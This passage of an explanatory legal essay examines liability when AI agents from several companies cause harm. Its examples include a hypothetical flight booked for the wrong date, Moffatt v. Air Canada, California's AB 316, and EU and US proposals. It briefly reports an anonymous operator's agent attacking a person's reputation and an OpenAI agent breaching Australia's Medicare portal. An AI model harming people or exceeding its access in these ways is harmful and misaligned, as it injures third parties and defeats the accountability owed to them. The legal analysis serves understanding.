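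OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

| | MJ Rathbun | Medicare portal |
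|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent | An operator who stayed anonymous | OpenAI |
| Who explained | The operator, in part, after Shambaugh had investigated | OpenAI, first by email and later in public |
| Who repaired the damage | Shambaugh, who spent hours publishing his own account | Services Australia, which investigated and secured the portal |
| Who bore consequences | Shambaugh, whose reputation was at risk; the operator apparently lost only the agent | OpenAI, which apologised, promised funding for cyber defences and faced an inquiry |

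In both cases, the victim had to do most of the repair work. Either could have happened without a chain, since one agent with the wrong permissions was enough. A chain could have made each case harder to investigate, but accountability had already failed for simpler reasons.

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and make operators liable for their agents. If the platform had required a verified ownership record, he would have had the owner's name on the day of the attack. In the Australian case, OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the principal, so such a record would have added nothing, and dividing responsibility according to who had control would have changed little.

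The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this created no new duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

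In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). By early December, these apparently did not include a fine. The government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A rule that gave companies 72 hours to report a breach would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach in its own records.

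## How does the law assign liability for a chain of agents?

A company generally can't escape liability by blaming its software, but no court appears to have decided how several companies should share a loss that their agents caused together. A customer who loses money usually has her best claim under her contract with the company she dealt with. Claims against the other companies are harder because the law often gives little protection against purely financial loss and the customer rarely has the records that would show what went wrong.

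### A business cannot blame its software

The best-known case involves a chatbot that gave information but could not act. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking an Air Canada flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrongly said that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

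According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The tribunal also said that Air Canada was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". This was the tribunal's description of a vaguer argument, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own words. The decision binds no other court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, rightly warns that it is low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

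California put the same principle into a statute, AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code), which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was partly at fault.

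The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". According to the state senate's analysis, *AB 316* (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025), no defendant is known to have won with the banned argument. AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so a customer still has to prove her case under existing law. Business groups feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, though not that the agent acted by itself. Courts will have to decide how different those two arguments are.

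### A flight on the wrong date

Suppose Dana has moved to California and asks company X's travel assistant to book her a flight on 5 June. X's orchestrator picks company Y's booking agent from a registry and writes the date as 05/06, with the day first. Y's agent passes the date to company Z's ticketing agent, which reads it in the American way, with the month first, and buys a non-refundable $600 ticket for 6 May. X's assistant tells Dana only that her flight is booked and gives her a booking number. She discovers the mistake when she tries to check in.

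No single output was plainly wrong, since 5 June is normally written as 05/06 in some places and 05/06 is normally read as 6 May in others. Nobody at X chose Y or had heard of Z. AB 316 stops each company from blaming its own agent's autonomy, but X and Z can still blame each other.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim against any of the three companies, Dana must prove that it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a loss the law compensates. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored its outputs and kept people involved. X is vulnerable because its assistant spent $600 without first showing Dana the date.

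American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $p$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < pL.$$

If X's assistant books the wrong date once in 2,000 bookings and the average loss is $600, the expected loss is 30 cents per booking. If a confirmation screen would have prevented these errors for five cents per booking, X was careless to leave it out. Judges use the formula as a guide, but the probability is often hard to estimate. Z, for example, may have no idea how often other companies' agents send it ambiguous dates.

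The law doesn't require a single decisive step, so causation is in one respect easier to establish than in the research on failure attribution. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Dana would have flown on 5 June if X had written out the month, or if Y or Z had asked which month was meant, so all three companies can be causes of the loss. This test fails when either of two errors would have caused the loss on its own, as in the earlier case where the shop sent only £3.90, and to a closed card. Californian courts therefore ask whether each error was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

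Proving any of this requires records, and Dana has only a ticket and a booking number. Suppose the logs are gone and exactly one of the three companies confused the date, with each equally likely to have done so. To win against any one company, Dana has to show that it was more likely than not to blame. A one-in-three chance isn't enough, so she would ordinarily lose against all three, even though one of them caused her loss.

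Even with complete records, Dana's claim could fail because she has lost only money. California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage, but they make exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the state's supreme court let a restaurant sue a building contractor whose delays had cost it business, although the two had no contract. One factor was how directly the work was meant to affect the restaurant. Dana could argue that Z bought the ticket specifically for her.

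Negligent misrepresentation is another way to recover financial loss, and Moffatt won on that basis. If X's assistant had told Dana that her flight was booked for 5 June, she could make a similar claim against X. A claim against Y or Z would be harder because they never told her anything.

### Agency law and vicarious liability

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Software doesn't qualify, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In Dana's case, therefore, only the companies could be legal agents.

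Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrongdoing, as when an employer pays for the harm caused by an employee's careless driving. To use it against X, Dana would have to prove that Y or Z did something wrong and that X had enough control over how they worked. Both are difficult to prove, because Y and Z may not have been careless, and they look like independent contractors, whose customers usually aren't liable for their carelessness.

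The rule on subagents fits a chain better. Under the *Restatement*, an agent that appoints someone else to do part of its job is responsible to the principal for what that subagent does. Here Dana is the principal, X is the agent that agreed to book her flight, and Y and perhaps Z are subagents. Dana would have to prove that X agreed to act on her behalf and gave Y part of that job. Her claim may fail if, under X's terms, it only introduces customers to independent sellers, or if the court sees Y and Z as ordinary suppliers.

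Agency law can also work against Dana. She gave X's assistant permission to buy a ticket for 5 June, not 6 May, but the airline may reasonably have believed that she had approved the purchase. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it could bind her to the ticket. If she had noticed the date and decided to fly on 6 May anyway, she would probably have ratified the purchase, and the law would treat it as authorised from the start.

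In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied employers with AI screening tools, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated. The ruling suggests that a supplier further down the chain can sometimes be liable directly, though it rests on the wording of discrimination laws.

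*Amazon v. Perplexity* involved an actual AI agent, Perplexity's Comet, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity from doing this, reasoning that it had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. If the appeals court upholds that reasoning, an airline could have a claim against the owner of an agent in Dana's chain that entered its website, even if Dana had fully approved what the agent did.

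### Product liability and its component-parts rule

Product liability can make even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The customer must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. Courts have not settled whether an AI agent counts as a product. Dana's claim would almost certainly fail anyway, because product liability in California doesn't normally cover purely financial loss.

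Suppose instead that Dana needed medicine on 6 May, the chain ordered it for 5 June because of a similar confusion, and she became seriously ill. She could argue that the chain had a defective design because it acted on an ambiguous date without asking her. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that courts will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible, and it was clearly feasible to have the chain ask Dana to confirm the date.

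The component-parts rule determines which company is liable for that design. A component's maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a larger product and this made the product defective. Otherwise, the claim is against whoever assembled the finished product. Y and Z would argue that their agents worked as intended and that X assembled them badly.

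X could reply that it never assembled anything, because its orchestrator chose Y's agent during the run. This shouldn't excuse X much, since X wrote the program that made the choice. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, although another company had sold it through Amazon's website. The court relied on Amazon's role in storing, selling and shipping the battery. X likewise presented the service to Dana, took the order and controlled how her money was spent. The greater danger for Dana is that a court sees three separate products, each working as designed, and finds no defect in any.

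### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability is a rule about who pays, not a separate claim, so Dana must first prove that at least two companies are liable for the same loss. She can then collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can seek the others' shares from them.

Suppose a court finds X 50% at fault for the $600 loss, Y 10% and Z 40%. Under joint and several liability, Dana could collect the full $600 from X, which could then claim $60 from Y and $240 from Z. If Z were bankrupt, X would have to deal with the shortfall. Under several liability, where each company owes only its own share, Dana would get only $360 because Z couldn't pay its $240. California generally keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, but many other states have limited it.

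Courts can also help a plaintiff who can't tell which defendant caused her injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Dana could use that rule to overcome the one-in-three problem, but only if she showed that all three companies had been careless.

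*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is closer to her situation. A patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses who had handled him to explain what had happened. Like those doctors and nurses, X, Y and Z have information that the injured person lacks. But courts have rarely extended the rule beyond medicine.

### Contracts that cap or shift the loss

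Dana's simplest claim is that X broke its contract. She must prove that X agreed to book a flight on 5 June, that it failed to do so, and that she lost $600 as a result. Contract law covers this kind of financial loss. She doesn't have to show which agent got the date wrong or that anyone was careless. This matters for a $600 claim, because hiring an expert to examine three companies' logs could easily cost more than the ticket.

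The claim may fail because of X's terms. In them, X might promise only to "assist" with bookings, tell customers to check every ticket, or cap its liability at a $20 monthly fee. A Californian court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which broadly means that X imposed it unfairly and it is too one-sided. Dana has no contract with Y or Z, so this claim is only against X.

The companies can agree to divide the loss differently. Y might have promised to cover any loss that its agent causes, or it might have capped its liability to X at $50. Frankfurt Kurnit expects some vendors to make human oversight a condition of the agreement, in which case X could lose its protection by leaving out the confirmation screen. These arrangements don't bind Dana, but they affect which company has a reason to fix the problem. If Y's cap holds and X has no contract with Z, X bears most of the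 cost of errors in agents that it can't inspect.

Two American proposals would restrict such terms. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability towards the companies that deploy their systems, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It could also make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would void business contracts that move a frontier developer's liability onto others.

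### The same booking in the European Union

If Dana lived in the EU, three laws would seem relevant, but none would directly get her the price of the ticket.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Would it help Dana recover $600? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Partly in force; the main high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Not directly, because it gives regulators powers and companies duties but creates no claim for damages |
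| Product Liability Directive | Due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date | No, because it excludes purely financial loss |
| AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022; the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 | It might have made causation easier to prove where national law covers such losses |

#### Providers and deployers

The AI Act places most of its duties on two kinds of company, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. X, Y and Z are each the provider of their own agent. X may also be a deployer of Y's agent, but it isn't clear whether a company "uses" an agent that its software found during a run.

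Osmond and Jego argue that the division no longer holds when a deployer takes an open-weight model, puts it in a loop and gives it access to a live database, because the deployer has made a very different system from the one the provider released. The Act partly addresses this. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Booking flights isn't a high-risk use, so this rule would not apply to X.

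If the same chain screened job applicants, X would have many more legal duties. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. This requirement is hard to meet when an orchestrator picks its partners from a registry during a run. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, though the Act doesn't specifically require a record of every handoff.

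These duties have been slow to take effect. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for most standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, and the European Parliamentary Research Service expects the whole Act to take effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

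#### Defective software

The new Product Liability Directive is more useful for harm other than financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use for work. If the chain of agents had deleted Dana's family photographs while tidying her online storage, she could claim for the cost of recovering them.

The Directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, so Dana wouldn't have to argue about whether an agent counts. She would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive helps her in three ways:

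- **Disclosure of evidence:** once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- **Presumption of a defect:** the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
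- **Presumptions for complex cases:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both once she shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut this.

Under the Directive, the maker of a defective component is also liable, alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, if the component was added within that manufacturer's control. This includes additions by others that the manufacturer authorised. X might say that it never authorised Z's agent. Dana would answer that X built an orchestrator to find partners that could bring in others. National courts will have to settle this question, which is the most important uncertainty for chains under the Directive. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and their contracts can't take away the injured person's claim.

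#### The gap left by the withdrawn directive

The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault. In some cases, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. Dana would still have had to prove the fault itself, and the law of Dana's country would have had to allow compensation for financial loss.

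Without that directive, her claim depends on her contract with X and on national law. French law compensates purely financial loss fairly readily, while Germany's main rule on negligence does not. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the renewed calls for EU legislation. Dana's case supports the concern about gaps, because the EU's most generous liability rules exclude the kind of loss that agents with payment tools are especially likely to cause.

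### Does the law assume a single agent?

In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that current law assumes one AI system with one chain of command. A developer builds the system, a deployer installs it, a user directs it, and one or more of them are liable for any harm. This model relies on a person having authorised a specific system to act, and on somebody being able to identify its developer. Both assumptions may fail if one company's orchestrator chooses a second company's agent, which then calls a third company's agent.

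Srinivasan finds a resulting problem in three areas of law. The component-parts rule expects someone to have chosen the components in advance. Vicarious liability needs a principal who authorised the action. And a court can't divide fault among several companies without a record of what passed between their agents. Srinivasan calls this last problem the crux and proposes three measures:

1. Regulators should require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.
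2. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to a developer.
3. Legislators should specify how to allocate liability when agents from different companies combine without a person's direct approval. The options include joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise.

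Courts have long divided losses among many contributors. The rule on subagents already covers work that one company passes to another. *Bolger* shows that a company can be liable for a product that someone else supplied through its system, and *Summers* and *Ybarra* deal with uncertainty about who caused the harm. AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence of anyone else's fault, so it allows for more than one company being involved. Its wording denies the autonomy defence to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI in question, which answers Srinivasan's objection that it fails to specify which company in a chain loses that defence.

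The reply is convincing about how to divide a loss once a court has the facts, but much less so about how a customer gets those facts. *Summers* requires proof that every defendant was careless, *Ybarra* has a narrow scope, and a customer can't use a lawsuit to obtain logs that nobody kept. Srinivasan's case for handoff records and agent identities is therefore stronger than the case that existing doctrines can't be applied to several agents.

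A presumption that the orchestrator's developer is liable could also lead to better records without a detailed logging rule. If X had to pay unless it could prove that another company was mainly at fault, it would have a reason to keep every message it sent to Y and to insist that Y keep its messages to Z.

The presumption has drawbacks. The company that develops an orchestrator may not be the one that runs it. If X had downloaded the orchestrator for free and given it access to an open registry, X should be liable before the developer is. A presumption could also lead companies to use only their own agents, which would make failures easier to trace but could shut out smaller competitors. For Dana's booking, it would be better to put the presumption on the company that offers the service to the customer, because that company can set spending limits, choose which partners to allow and buy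 insurance.

### New American proposals

*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a broader dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Under the first approach, strict liability, Dana wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But it wouldn't settle which company should pay, especially when a business builds its agent on an open model that another company hosts.

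Members of the US Congress have proposed making AI developers more widely liable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives released as a discussion draft in December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. One of its sponsors is a Republican. The proposal would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

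This form of liability fits an attack on an outsider, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, better than it fits Dana's booking. The bill focuses on frontier AI, so in Dana's case the relevant developer might be a fourth company that supplied the model behind all three agents. That company could argue that Dana was a customer of the service, not a third party, and that its model did what the instructions reasonably seemed to mean. Even if the draft becomes law, she may do better to ask X for her $600 under their contract.
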